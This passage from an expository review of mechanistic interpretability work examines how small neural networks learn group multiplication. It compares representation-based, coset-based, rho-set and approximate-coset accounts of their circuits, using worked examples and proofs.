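|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sends 1 to 1 (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x sends 2 to 1 (2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
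| x sends 3 to 1 (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x sends 4 to 1 (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x sends 5 to 1 (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Each of the 25 cells covers 24 × 24 = 576 input pairs. The preactivation is zero in the five diagonal cells, which contain exactly the pairs whose product lies in the shared coset. The neuron fires in the ten cells above the diagonal, with an activation between 2 and 8. In the ten cells below the diagonal, the preactivation is negative and the ReLU clips it to zero.

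If the neuron fires, then, xy must be outside the shared coset. When the activation is zero, xy may or may not be in the coset, because only five of the 15 cells with zero activation belong to it. An activation of zero therefore raises the probability that xy sends 5 to 1 from one in five to one in three.

A second neuron with all its input values negated removes the uncertainty. Its preactivation is 2(j − i), so it fires in the ten cells that the first neuron clips. Together they give

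ReLU[2(i − j)] + ReLU[2(j − i)] = 2|i − j|,

which is 0 if xy lies in the shared coset and at least 2 if it does not. In the trained networks, Stander and colleagues found anywhere from one to fifteen neurons for a single coset. The median depended on the subgroup but was around four.

The same construction works for any subgroup H. Let K = g⁻¹Hg, so that Hg and gK are the same set. If x lies in the right coset Hu and y lies in the left coset vK, then xy lies in HuvK. When uv = g, this is HgK = gKK = gK, the shared coset. For each right coset of H, exactly one left coset of K gives this result. If y lies in any other left coset of K, xy lies outside gK.

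For H₁ and H₅, the products in an off-diagonal cell are the 96 permutations outside the shared coset, each appearing six times. The two cosets therefore determine only whether xy sends 5 to 1.

### From 25 detectors to a permutation

Suppose the network has a detector for each of the 25 cosets of the form "all permutations that send p to q". For each object p, four of the five detectors fire, and the silent one shows where p goes. For example, the permutation that Stander and colleagues use as their example reverses the order of the five objects. It leaves object 3 in place, so the detector for "3 goes to 3" is silent. The five silent detectors, one for each object, identify the permutation.

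The unembedding converts this pattern into logits. When a neuron fires, its outgoing weights lower the logits of the permutations in its coset and raise those of the others. If z = xy, none of the detectors for z's five cosets fire. A wrong candidate sends at least two objects to the wrong place, so at least two detectors lower its logit. The logit of z roughly counts the cosets that z and xy share. This count correlates with a character, so the logits can match GCR's prediction without any matrix multiplication.

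Single neurons separate cosets imprecisely. In one network, four neurons detected whether the product was in the coset of elements that fix object 1. Each neuron's effects on the logits inside that coset overlapped with its effects on the logits outside it, and the unembedding summed the contributions of all four.

Networks can also use other subgroups. F20, for example, has six conjugates, which give 36 shared cosets of 20 permutations each. Every S5 network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups H_i, and networks that relied mostly on one kind of subgroup generally relied on the H_i. Many networks mixed several kinds and had only one or two neurons for some of them.

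### Measuring concentration on cosets

A plot can show that a neuron has only a few values, but it's hard to tell by eye which subgroup is responsible. Stander and colleagues therefore defined the coset concentration of a function f with respect to a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on one coset of H) / Var(f),

where the sum runs over the cosets of H. If f is constant on every coset, C_H is 0. If H is the whole group, there is only one coset and C_H is 1.

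The measure grows with the number of cosets because its numerator adds the variances rather than averaging them. F20 has six cosets, so C_H is below 1 only if the average variance within a coset is less than a sixth of the total. Stander and colleagues treat 1 as the point where cosets stop being informative, but there can still be a good deal of structure when C_H is above 1.

In one of their own neurons, for example, C_H for F20 was 2.96 at 100,000 training steps, so the average variance within a coset was about half the total. The neuron already gave one coset strongly negative values. By 130,000 steps, C_H had dropped below 10⁻⁵, while the variance of the neuron's left values had risen from 5.23 to 9.06. The values had therefore become almost identical within each coset and moved further apart between cosets.

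S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to search them all for the one with the lowest C_H for each neuron. The subgroup that contains only the identity is uninformative because its cosets have one element each, which makes C_H = 0 for any function. Across the 128 S5 networks and 100 S6 networks, over 99.2% of the neurons had a minimum below 1, and the vast majority of those were below 10⁻⁶. Random numbers would very rarely give such low values. On S5 they would give a C_H of about 2 for A5 and more for the smaller subgroups. In a typical S5 run, the median neuron's minimum stayed near 1 for much of training, then fell abruptly to nearly zero as the validation loss became small.

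To find out whether these neurons produce the network's answers, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose minimum C_H was at or above a threshold and measured the accuracy again:

| Threshold | Effect on the 128 S5 networks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 126 networks keep their accuracy; the other two fall to 99% and 98% |
| 10⁻⁵ | the median network loses 24 of its 128 neurons; median and 25th-percentile accuracy are still 100% |
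| 10⁻⁶ | 25th-percentile accuracy begins to fall |
| 10⁻⁷ | the median network loses 42 neurons; median accuracy is still 100%, but many networks fail |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because fewer than 1% of all neurons reach the threshold. That is about one neuron per S5 network, and a network might well still work without any one neuron. The second row is stronger evidence because, in the median network, the roughly 104 remaining neurons are all very nearly constant on cosets and solve the task by themselves.

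Even so, this result doesn't favour cosets over representations. The neurons that concentrate on cosets are largely the same ones that concentrate on irreps, so a network should need them under either account. Removing neurons shows which ones matter but not what they compute, so Stander and colleagues also ran a set of causal interventions to test that.

### Findings that GCR does not predict

The most direct evidence that GCR is incomplete is that networks consistently learn combinations of matrix entries that are constant on cosets. Almost any combination of the standard irrep's 16 matrix entries takes 120 different values on the 120 permutations. The combinations that are constant on the right cosets of H₁ form only a four-dimensional subspace of the 16 dimensions. GCR does not explain why networks learn combinations from such small subspaces.

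Stander and colleagues also argue that the two accounts can't be the same explanation in different words, because subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one:

| Group | Subgroups | Irreps |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 156 | 7 |
| S6 | 1,455 | 11 |
| S8 | 151,221 | 22 |
| S10 | 29,594,446 | 42 |
| S12 | 10,594,925,360 | 77 |

These counts somewhat exaggerate the mismatch, because the coset circuit uses conjugate subgroups together. Apart from the whole group and the identity, the subgroups of S5 fall into 17 conjugacy classes. For only three of these classes does the marker of a coset lie in a single irrep once we subtract the constant part. That irrep is the standard one for the H_i, (2,2,1) for F20 and the sign for A5.

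Their main example is D10, the group of the ten rotations and reflections of a pentagon. The marker of a D10 coset has 45.5% of its variance in each of the two five-dimensional irreps, (3,2) and (2,2,1), and about 9% in the sign irrep (the paper's figure of 1% is evidently a mistake). In the trained networks, D10 neurons were in either the (3,2) irrep or the (2,2,1) irrep, depending on the run. Stander and colleagues say that, under GCR, the two cases would count as different circuits even though they behave identically.

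D10 neurons in the two five-dimensional irreps behave somewhat differently, however. D10 consists of the even permutations in F20, so each of the six cosets of F20 splits into two cosets of D10, one even and one odd. The functions that are constant on D10's 12 cosets form a 12-dimensional space, with one dimension for the trivial irrep, one for the sign and five for each five-dimensional irrep. The functions that are constant on F20's six cosets make up the trivial dimension and all five (2,2,1) dimensions of this space. A D10 neuron in the (2,2,1) irrep is therefore also an F20 neuron and takes the same value on the even and odd halves of each F20 coset, whereas one in the (3,2) irrep takes opposite values on the two halves.

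The (3,2) irrep is a better example because it contains some functions that are constant on the cosets of D10 and others that are constant on the cosets of S3 × S2, the 12 permutations that map each of the sets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} to itself. Knowing that a neuron lies in this irrep therefore doesn't tell us which cosets it detects.

Because of this mismatch, the coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. In the H₁ and H₅ neuron, adding 10 to every left value and subtracting 10 from every right value would leave every preactivation unchanged and both functions constant on cosets, but it would give each function a component in the trivial irrep. Wu and colleagues point out that coset concentration doesn't explain why trained networks lack such mixtures. Stander and colleagues concede in their appendix that they can't explain this. They observe that the values on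 different cosets are arranged so that all but one irrep cancel, and suggest that this may be because training tends to raise the correct answer's score further above the others.

Their remaining evidence comes from the outgoing weights, which had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons that detect the same coset. For neurons that share only a conjugacy class, such as one for H₁ and one for H₂, the average was −0.2%, about the same as the baseline of −0.3%. Neurons in one conjugacy class often share an irrep too, so Stander and colleagues conclude that the networks combine neurons by coset rather than by irrep or conjugacy class.

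Perfect detectors for the 25 cosets would produce about the same averages. The markers for "1 goes to 2" and "1 goes to 3" can't both equal 1, and their correlation is −1/4. The markers for "1 goes to 2" and "3 goes to 4" can both equal 1, and their correlation is 1/16. Each marker has a correlation of −1/4 with eight others and 1/16 with the remaining 16, so the average is −1/24, or about −4%.

It is less clear that these figures count against GCR. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how the 16 matrix entries are divided among the neurons, so GCR makes no definite prediction about these correlations. The detectors also can't all have been clean. The correlations within a coset had a mean of 81.4% and a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points. Since no correlation can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means some pairs had negative correlations.

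### What coset membership leaves open

Wu and colleagues found coset concentration in all the networks they examined, but they argue that it leaves too many of the weights unexplained to account for the correct answers.

A small part of the objection is that the coset account does not mention the output bias. Stander and colleagues list no bias in their architecture, and in Wu and colleagues' networks only the sign circuit uses the output bias.

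A more serious problem is that the coset account doesn't explain why training should find a good set of preactivation values. In the H₁ and H₅ neuron, any five different numbers L₁ to L₅ would meet the account's requirements. If the neuron receives L_j from x and −L_i from y, the preactivation is L_j − L_i, which is zero exactly when i = j. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 would work, but so would 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4. With the second set, six of the 20 cells outside the shared coset have preactivations within 0.02 of zero, and the network could hardly distinguish them from the cells inside.

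Stander and colleagues also require only that a neuron's outgoing weights be lower for permutations inside its coset than for those outside. The weights for the 96 permutations outside could differ widely, so when the neuron fires, it might raise the logit of a wrong answer more than that of the correct one.

Wu and colleagues worked out extra conditions that would close these gaps. In addition to the coset pattern, they assume the following:

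- Each neuron has the same outgoing weight for every candidate outside its coset, and this weight is higher than any of its weights inside.
- The output bias is zero.
- For any two different group elements, there is a coset that contains the second but not the first, and whenever xy lies outside this coset, at least one of the neurons for it fires.

Under these conditions the network always scores the correct answer xy higher than any wrong candidate z. A neuron fires only if xy lies outside its coset, so each neuron that fires gives xy its highest outgoing weight and gives z the same or less. By the last condition, some coset contains z but not xy, and at least one neuron for that coset fires and gives xy a strictly higher weight than z.

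The idealised set of 25 two-neuron detectors can meet all of these conditions. Stander and colleagues did not check how closely their trained networks meet them. Wu and colleagues found that their own trained networks do not match the conditions closely. When they tried to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the coset account alone, they got 0% for all 100 of their S5 networks, whose actual accuracy averaged 100%.

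## The view that both describe one circuit of permuted vectors

GCR does not specify which combination of matrix entries a neuron uses, and the coset account does not specify which value the neuron takes on each coset. Wu and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that determines both. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute, and the neurons that share such a set form one circuit. A short calculation then gives the circuit's score for every candidate answer.

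### ρ-sets

Wu and colleagues call a finite set B of vectors a ρ-set if every matrix ρ(g) permutes the vectors in B. The five evenly spaced vectors b₁, …, b₅ of the standard irrep of S5 are an example. They lie in four dimensions, but smaller groups give sets in three dimensions. Wu and colleagues extracted four vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S4. A network trained on A5, which has the same structure as the rotations of an icosahedron, had learned the icosahedron's 12 corners.

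Every vector b belongs to some ρ-set, because its images ρ(g)b under all the group elements form one. The important difference between vectors is how many distinct images they have. Most vectors in the standard irrep of S5 have 120, but b₁ has only five, because the 24 permutations that fix object 1 also fix b₁. The elements that fix a vector form a subgroup called its stabiliser. The number of images is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser, so a small ρ-set requires a large stabiliser.

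The smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep, six for the (2,2,1) irrep, ten for the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, ten for the (3,2) irrep and 20 for the six-dimensional one. (One of the paper's tables gives 12 for the (3,2) irrep, but another lists a 12-element subgroup, which yields a set of ten.) A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard irrep needs 25 neurons and the six-dimensional one needs 400, but the S5 networks have only 128.

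### One neuron for each pair of vectors

Apart from positive scale factors, each neuron in a circuit has the weights

w_l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,

w_r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,

w_u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′,

where bᵀv means the inner product of b and v. The vectors b and b′ belong to the ρ-set and differ from neuron to neuron. The vector a need not belong to it, but is the same throughout the circuit. Trained networks often have several neurons for one pair (b, b′), scaled so that every pair makes the same total contribution.

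For the standard irrep, a is a list of five numbers a₁, …, a₅ that sum to zero, and its inner product with b_i is a_i. The neuron with b = b₁ and b′ = b₅ has left value a_j if x sends j to 1, and right value −a_i if y sends 5 to i. Its outgoing weight is −4/5 for the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1, and 1/5 for all the others.

With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), its left and right values equal those of the H₁ and H₅ neuron that Stander and colleagues used as their example. That neuron therefore fits into a circuit of 25 neurons, all with the same five input values up to scale. The circuit also determines the outgoing weights, which the coset account left largely unspecified.

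Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, another version of the same paper, describe how they arrived at this form. They began with the finding of Chughtai and colleagues that each neuron uses one irrep, which means that its three functions can be written as

w_l(x) = tr(ρ(x)L), w_r(y) = tr(ρ(y)R), w_u(z) = tr(ρ(z)U),

for some d × d matrices L, R and U. They estimated these matrices by linear regression and looked for structure in them. By analogy with a known circuit for modular addition, they guessed that U would be a positive multiple of RL, and the weights confirmed it. All three matrices also turned out to have rank one, so each is the product of a column vector and a row vector. This is where the vectors a, b and b′ come from: L is proportional to abᵀ, and R to −b′aᵀ.

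In the networks that fit the account, all the neurons that used the same irrep had nearly the same a. The vectors b and b′ fell into tight clusters, and the matrices ρ(g) permuted the cluster centres. In the simplest case, every b was paired with every b′. Some networks had several ρ-sets for one irrep, and their vectors were paired only within each set.

For a neuron in the standard irrep, L, R and U have 48 entries in total. If the account is right, the shared vector a, a choice among 25 pairs, and the neuron's scale determine all of them.

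### The change of variables

Adding up the neurons of one circuit gives

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, b′) from B. Now let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. Since the matrices only permute B, c runs through all of B as b does, and c′ does so as b′ does. The matrices also preserve lengths and angles, so ρ(x) can move to the other side of an inner product if it becomes ρ(x⁻¹). The three quantities in the sum become

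bᵀρ(x)a = cᵀa,

aᵀρ(y)b′ = aᵀc′,

bᵀρ(z)b′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′.

Writing g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, we get

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(g)c′ · ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)].

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU, and x, y and z now matter only through g. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The correct answer z = xy corresponds to g = e.

Multiplying x on the left by some element h, or y on the right, therefore only reassigns the scores among the candidates. All 14,400 input pairs of S5 produce the same 120 scores in different orders. If the circuit gives the right product for one pair, it does so for every pair, so one forward pass is enough to check it. The architecture does not force the network to have this symmetry. The sign circuit also has it, as does any sum of such circuits.

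### The scores for the standard irrep

In the standard irrep, b_iᵀρ(g)b_j is 4/5 if g sends j to i and −1/5 if it does not. Substituting this into the last formula gives

f = (1/5) Σ ReLU[a_i − a_j] − Σ ReLU[a_g(j) − a_j],

where a_g(j) is the entry of a at the position to which g sends j. The first sum runs over all pairs i and j and is the same for every candidate. The second runs over the five objects. Its differences a_g(j) − a_j add up to zero, because every entry of a occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Their positive parts therefore make up half of their total absolute size, and

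f = constant − ½ Σ |a_g(j) − a_j|.

No permutation scores higher than the identity, where every difference is zero and the score equals the constant. If the five entries of a are all different, no other permutation ties with it, because a tie would require a_g(j) = a_j for every j.

For a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the constant is 40/5 = 8. The table gives the scores that follow from the formula, along with the character of the standard irrep:

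| g | ½ Σ \|a_g(j) − a_j\| | Circuit's score | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| swap 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| rotate 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| swap 1 and 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| swap 1 and 5, and 2 and 4 | 12 | −4 | 0 |

The character is also bi-equivariant and peaks at the identity, but gives every swap the same value. In the circuit, the score of a swap depends on how far apart the two entries of a that it exchanges are. A ρ-set circuit with this a thus picks the right answer without computing GCR's score.

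The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer equals the smallest gap between two entries of a, which is 2 in the example. This quantifies the objection that Wu and colleagues raised against the coset account. Values such as 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4 still give the right answer in an exact circuit, but the lead is only 0.01, which slight errors in the weights could erase. For a given length of a, evenly spaced entries give the largest lead if the circuit works alone. Adding a sign circuit can increase the lead further. In the example, if the sign circuit adds 1 for even g and subtracts 1 for odd g, the identity scores 9 and the best wrong answers score 5, so the lead doubles from 2 to 4.

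### How the neurons make up for one another's silence

In the coset account, a second neuron with negated input values fires on the cells where the first should fire but doesn't. The 25-neuron circuit has only one neuron for each coset, yet it never gives a wrong answer.

Any wrong candidate z belongs to five of the cosets, one for each object. The corresponding five of the 25 neurons have preactivations a_g(j) − a_j, which add up to zero. If the entries of a are all different, some of these differences are nonzero, so at least one must be positive, and its neuron fires. This lowers the score of z relative to that of the correct answer, for which all five differences are zero.

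For example, suppose z differs from the correct answer by the swap of 1 and 2. Two of the neurons for z's cosets have nonzero preactivations, 2 and −2, and only the neuron with 2 detects the error. Having each coset's own neurons detect every product outside that coset is sufficient for perfect accuracy, but this circuit works without meeting that condition.

Wu and colleagues prove that the identity scores highest for irreps like the standard one, where the permutation representation on the ρ-set contains only that irrep and copies of the trivial one. The proof also covers the six vectors of the (2,2,1) irrep. For other irreps, they argue heuristically that the ReLU makes the terms with c = c′ vanish, and that at the identity the inner product is largest in these terms.

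A short argument extends the result to every ρ-set of a nontrivial real irrep. The vectors in such a set sum to zero, because every ρ(g) fixes their sum and a nontrivial irrep fixes only the zero vector. For each threshold t, let S be the sum of the vectors in B whose inner product with a is greater than t. The remaining vectors then sum to −S. Since ReLU[aᵀc − aᵀc′] is the length of the range of thresholds above aᵀc′ and below aᵀc, the circuit's score is the integral of Sᵀρ(g)S over all thresholds. Because ρ(g) preserves lengths, Sᵀρ(g)S is largest when ρ(g) fixes S, as the identity does at every threshold. If no two vectors in B have the same inner product with a, only elements for which ρ(g) is the identity matrix reach the maximum score.

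A complete icosahedron circuit for A5 would therefore also work. Wu and colleagues can't explain some trained networks because those networks differ from the circuit.

### How the three descriptions are related

Each set of a neuron's weights defines a function f on the group. Wu and colleagues call f a projected ρ-set if it has the form f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b and the stabiliser of b contains more than the identity. Such a function has both properties that the earlier teams reported. It is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g), so it lies in one irrep. If h is in the stabiliser, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)b, so f is constant on the stabiliser's left cosets.

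For the left input, the vectors appear in the opposite order, bᵀρ(x)a, so the function is constant on right cosets instead. Because b and b′ belong to the same circuit, some group element maps b to b′, so their stabilisers are conjugate. This explains the conjugate pairs of subgroups that Stander and colleagues observed.

Neither property implies the other. The character of the standard irrep lies in that irrep alone, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The indicator function of the coset of permutations that send i to j is constant on cosets, but it has components in both the trivial and standard irreps.

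Wu and colleagues also state the converse, that a function with both properties must be a projected ρ-set. This is true if the vectors fixed by H form a single line, through b. The function can be written as f(g) = tr(ρ(g)M). Because it is constant on the left cosets of H, ρ(h)M = M for every h in H, so H fixes each column of M. Every column is then a multiple of b, so M = baᵀ for some a, and f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b as required.

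This condition holds for H₁ and the standard irrep, and for the subgroups behind the other smallest ρ-sets of S5. The paper's lemma omits it, though, and the converse can fail without it. One counterexample is the number of objects among 4 and 5 that g fixes, minus its average of 2/5. This function equals b₄ᵀρ(g)b₄ + b₅ᵀρ(g)b₅, so it lies in the standard irrep. It is also constant on the cosets of the six-element subgroup that fixes both 4 and 5. But its matrix M has rank two, so no single pair of vectors a and b can produce it.

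The gap matters little for the circuit, because Wu and colleagues measured the rank of the matrices directly. A rank-one function has both of the earlier properties exactly when it is a projected ρ-set.

For each set of weights taken alone, the ρ-set account adds little to what the earlier teams had found between them, but they had missed how the parts fit together. Chughtai and colleagues identified the irreps but not the particular combinations of matrix entries. Stander and colleagues identified the cosets, and even gave an example with suitable values, but they analysed the detector for each coset separately and did not notice that the neurons share the vector a or that their input weights determine their outgoing weights.

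The account also describes the absence of a trivial component, which coset concentration left unexplained. The vectors in B sum to zero, so a neuron's values on the different cosets do too. The formula doesn't explain why training produces weights of this form.

### Networks that depart from the circuit

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. All had neurons confined to one irrep and constant on cosets, but only 55 fitted the full account. The other 45 differed from it in at least one of two ways.

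In some networks, a varies from neuron to neuron. The change of variables still works for the outgoing weights, but the a inside the ReLU then depends on which neuron a pair (c, c′) came from, and hence on x and y separately, so the proof of bi-equivariance fails. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights than those with a constant a, so Wu and colleagues suspected that training had reached a poor solution by chance. The different vectors a still all lie in a two-dimensional plane.

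They also argue heuristically that most networks should keep a constant, because this makes the network bi-equivariant, which gives the correct answer the same lead on every input pair. Earlier theoretical work had shown that solutions with the largest possible lead must be uniform in this way, and that training with very little weight decay favours such solutions.

In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) are missing. The relabelling then moves the gaps to different places for different inputs, so the scores again depend on x and y separately. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum from an incomplete set of pairs, as numerical integration estimates an integral from a limited number of points. They have not shown that this explains the networks' high accuracy.

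Missing pairs were more common in the other groups they tried. On S4, 48% of the networks departed from the account, and on A5, 78% did. For S4 they used 64 neurons and trained on 80% of the table. For A5 they used 256 neurons and much weaker weight decay, hoping to reduce the number of missing pairs, but this made no significant difference. They observed that the problem is worse when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group. S5 is an unusually favourable test case because it has a ρ-set of five vectors for 120 elements.

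The findings about single neurons held up better. In every finite group with only real irreps that Wu and colleagues examined, the three matrices of a neuron satisfied the expected product relation, had rank one and shared a vector a. Later, He and colleagues proved that, for squaring neurons, training almost always produces rank-one matrices with the same alignment between the two inputs and the output. Their theorem concerns each neuron separately and does not require the vectors b to come from a small ρ-set, or different neurons to share the same a.

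All the irreps of S5 can be written with real matrices, but some other groups have irreps that can't. Some of these are complex, meaning that their characters take non-real values. Others are quaternionic, meaning that their characters are real but no choice of axes makes all their matrices real. Wu and colleagues rewrote both types as real matrices of twice the dimension and repeated the regression. The coefficient matrices had a rank of about two for complex irreps and four for quaternionic ones. This is expected if the underlying matrix has rank one over the complex numbers or the quaternions, since writing it in real numbers multiplies its rank by two or four. For complex irreps, Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses the same circuit with complex vectors and takes the real part of each weight, though they describe this work as preliminary.

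## Approximate cosets for groups with few or no subgroups

The coset circuit depends on subgroups, but some of the groups that networks learn have almost none. The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, so a group with a prime number of elements, such as addition modulo 113, has only two subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group. The whole group has one coset, which contains every possible answer, so it can't help narrow them down. The cosets of the identity subgroup, {0}, are the 113 single elements. A network could in principle run the coset circuit on these, with a separate detector for each answer, but we couldn't detect this with coset concentration, which is always zero for single elements. Networks still learn this group, using cosines and sines at a few frequencies.

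McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, respond by loosening the definition of a coset. The neurons Stander and colleagues described give every element of a coset the same value, whereas the elements of an approximate coset only have to receive similar values.

### Neighbours after rescaling

For addition modulo n, their model of a first-layer neuron has one frequency k and two centres, p for the left input and q for the right:

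w_l(x) = cos[2πk(x − p)/n],

w_r(y) = cos[2πk(y − q)/n],

w_u(z) = α cos[2πk(z − p − q)/n],

where α is a positive constant. The formula of Wu and coworkers for a neuron in a ρ-set circuit gives the same three cosines when the matrices are rotations, including the rule that the outgoing centre is the sum of the two incoming ones.

If n = 11, k = 3 and p = 0, the left weight is cos(2π · 3x/11), which jumps up and down as x runs through 0, 1, 2, .... The values change smoothly if we count in steps of 4 instead, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so each step moves the cosine forward by one eleventh of a turn.

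| Steps of 4 away from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x | 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 8 | 1, 10 | 5, 6 | 2, 9 |
| Left weight | 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.65 | −0.96 |

The weight is positive on {3, 7, 0, 4, 8}, five neighbours on the rescaled circle. This set is an approximate coset, which consists of an element and all those up to some number of steps before it and some number after it. The frequency determines the step size.

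If k and n share a factor, the cosets are exact rather than approximate. With n = 66 and k = 11, the neuron's weight is cos(60° · x), which depends only on the remainder of x modulo 6. The weight is therefore the same on all 11 elements of a coset, and the six cosets form a circle. The weight is 1 on the central coset, ½ on the two beside it and negative on the other three.

McCracken and colleagues state as a theorem that a first-layer neuron fires on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. In the example with n = 11 and both centres at 0, the inputs 4 and 7 give a preactivation of 1.68, and their sum is 0, the candidate with the highest outgoing weight. But the neuron also fires very weakly for the inputs 0 and 9, whose sum is 9. The outgoing weight for 9 is −0.96α, so the neuron slightly lowers the score of the correct answer. The theorem still covers this case because the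 definition of an approximate coset puts no useful limit on the number of steps, and five steps each way from 0 reach every element of the group.

The cosine model itself has better support. In experiments on addition modulo 59, with 500 networks trained for each combination of architecture and width, a single cosine fitted the preactivations better as the hidden layer grew from 512 neurons to about 16,000. In multilayer perceptrons with one to four hidden layers, every first-layer neuron was then replaced with a fitted cosine, and every later neuron with a sum of cosines at the first layer's frequencies. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays.

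### The Chinese Remainder reading

The Chinese Remainder Theorem says that if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then the remainders of a number modulo those factors determine the number modulo n. Suppose x + y leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 3 and 4 modulo 5. Then x + y modulo 15 is in the coset {2, 5, 8, 11, 14} because of the first remainder and in the coset {4, 9, 14} because of the second, so it must be 14.

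A prime modulus has no such factors, but approximate cosets can do similar work. All the neurons of one frequency together give a candidate z a score close to a multiple of cos[2πk(z − x − y)/n], the cosine that GCR also predicts. For n = 11, the scores from frequencies 1 and 3 are as follows, by how far z lies from the correct answer:

| z minus the correct answer | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
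| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.61 |

Frequency 1 gives positive scores to the correct answer and the candidates within 2 of it. Frequency 3 gives positive scores to the correct answer and the candidates 3 or 4 away, so only the correct answer gets a positive score from both. It leads the next-highest candidate by 0.16 with either frequency alone and by 1.30 when the two scores are added.

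The network adds these scores rather than intersecting sets, so it resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem less closely than the example suggests. Larger moduli need more frequencies before the positive regions single out one candidate, but the sum can have a clear peak even when those regions leave more than one. McCracken and colleagues call the general scheme the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network uses a modest number of frequencies, has neurons with different centres for each one, and adds up the results.

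### How many frequencies are enough

The ordinary theorem splits n into at most log₂ n subproblems, since n can't have more prime factors than that. McCracken and colleagues argue that the approximate version also needs only a logarithmic number. Let m be the number of frequencies, λ the lead that each frequency should contribute on average, and P the desired probability of success. If the frequencies are random, they claim, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than λm with probability at least P whenever

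m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2P)] / [ln(π/λ) − 1].

With P = ½ and λ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is 4.7, and the transformer that Nanda and coworkers analysed used five frequencies.

The claim assumes that every neuron follows the cosine model, that all frequencies contribute equally, and that training picks frequencies as if at random. The paper calls it a theorem, but the proof relies on approximations and the appendix describes it as a heuristic. One step replaces 1 − cos θ with θ²/2, which is never smaller, so the proof overestimates the lead. The logarithmic growth is still correct, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, proves it under the same assumptions, with about 2.8 ln n frequencies instead of ln n.

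Across moduli from 3 to 4,999, logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies that trained networks learned. The one large exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn about n/2 frequencies, nearly all of them. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Using every frequency gives the largest possible lead, so the logarithm describes how few frequencies a network needs but doesn't explain why networks don't learn more.

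### Dihedral groups and beyond

Dihedral groups lie between the two extremes. The symmetries of a polygon with 59 sides include 59 reflections, each of which forms a two-element subgroup with the identity. The 59 rotations also form a subgroup, but because 59 is prime, its only subgroups are itself and the identity alone. In a 2025 workshop paper, McCracken and colleagues reported exact and approximate cosets in the preactivations of multilayer perceptrons trained on dihedral groups. They also plotted the shapes that sets of neurons trace out together.

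The ρ-set formula shows how both kinds can arise. Suppose a neuron's weights have the form f(g) = bᵀρ(g)a in a two-dimensional irrep. If a lies exactly on the mirror line of some reflection h, its stabiliser is {e, h}, and the neuron is constant on the left cosets of that subgroup. If a lies off the line, f takes different values on g and gh. For the 59-sided polygon, the mirror lines are about 3° apart, so a is always within 1.53° of one. If h is the reflection in that nearest line, f(g) and f(gh) differ by at most about 5% of the largest value f could take. For a triangle, where the lines are 60° apart, the difference can be as large as that maximum. On a large dihedral group, any neuron of this form is at least approximately constant on the cosets of a reflection subgroup.

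A follow-up paper, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026), reports the same algorithm in multilayer perceptrons and transformers. It groups neurons with similar activations into clusters. Each cluster corresponds to a Cayley graph, which joins every group element to the one reached by multiplying by a chosen step. (The circle of steps of 4 above is a Cayley graph of addition modulo 11.) Each cluster computes which class of equivalent elements contains the answer, and the logits sum the clusters' contributions. As with modular addition, a logarithmic number of clusters is enough.

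The same research team also studied groups with more subgroups. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) examined lists of numbers that add entry by entry modulo a prime $p$. They found neurons active only on coset structure, with strengths ordered by distance around a circle. Exact cosets are expected here because every irrep of such a group depends on one weighted sum of the entries modulo $p$, so it is constant on all the lists that share that sum.

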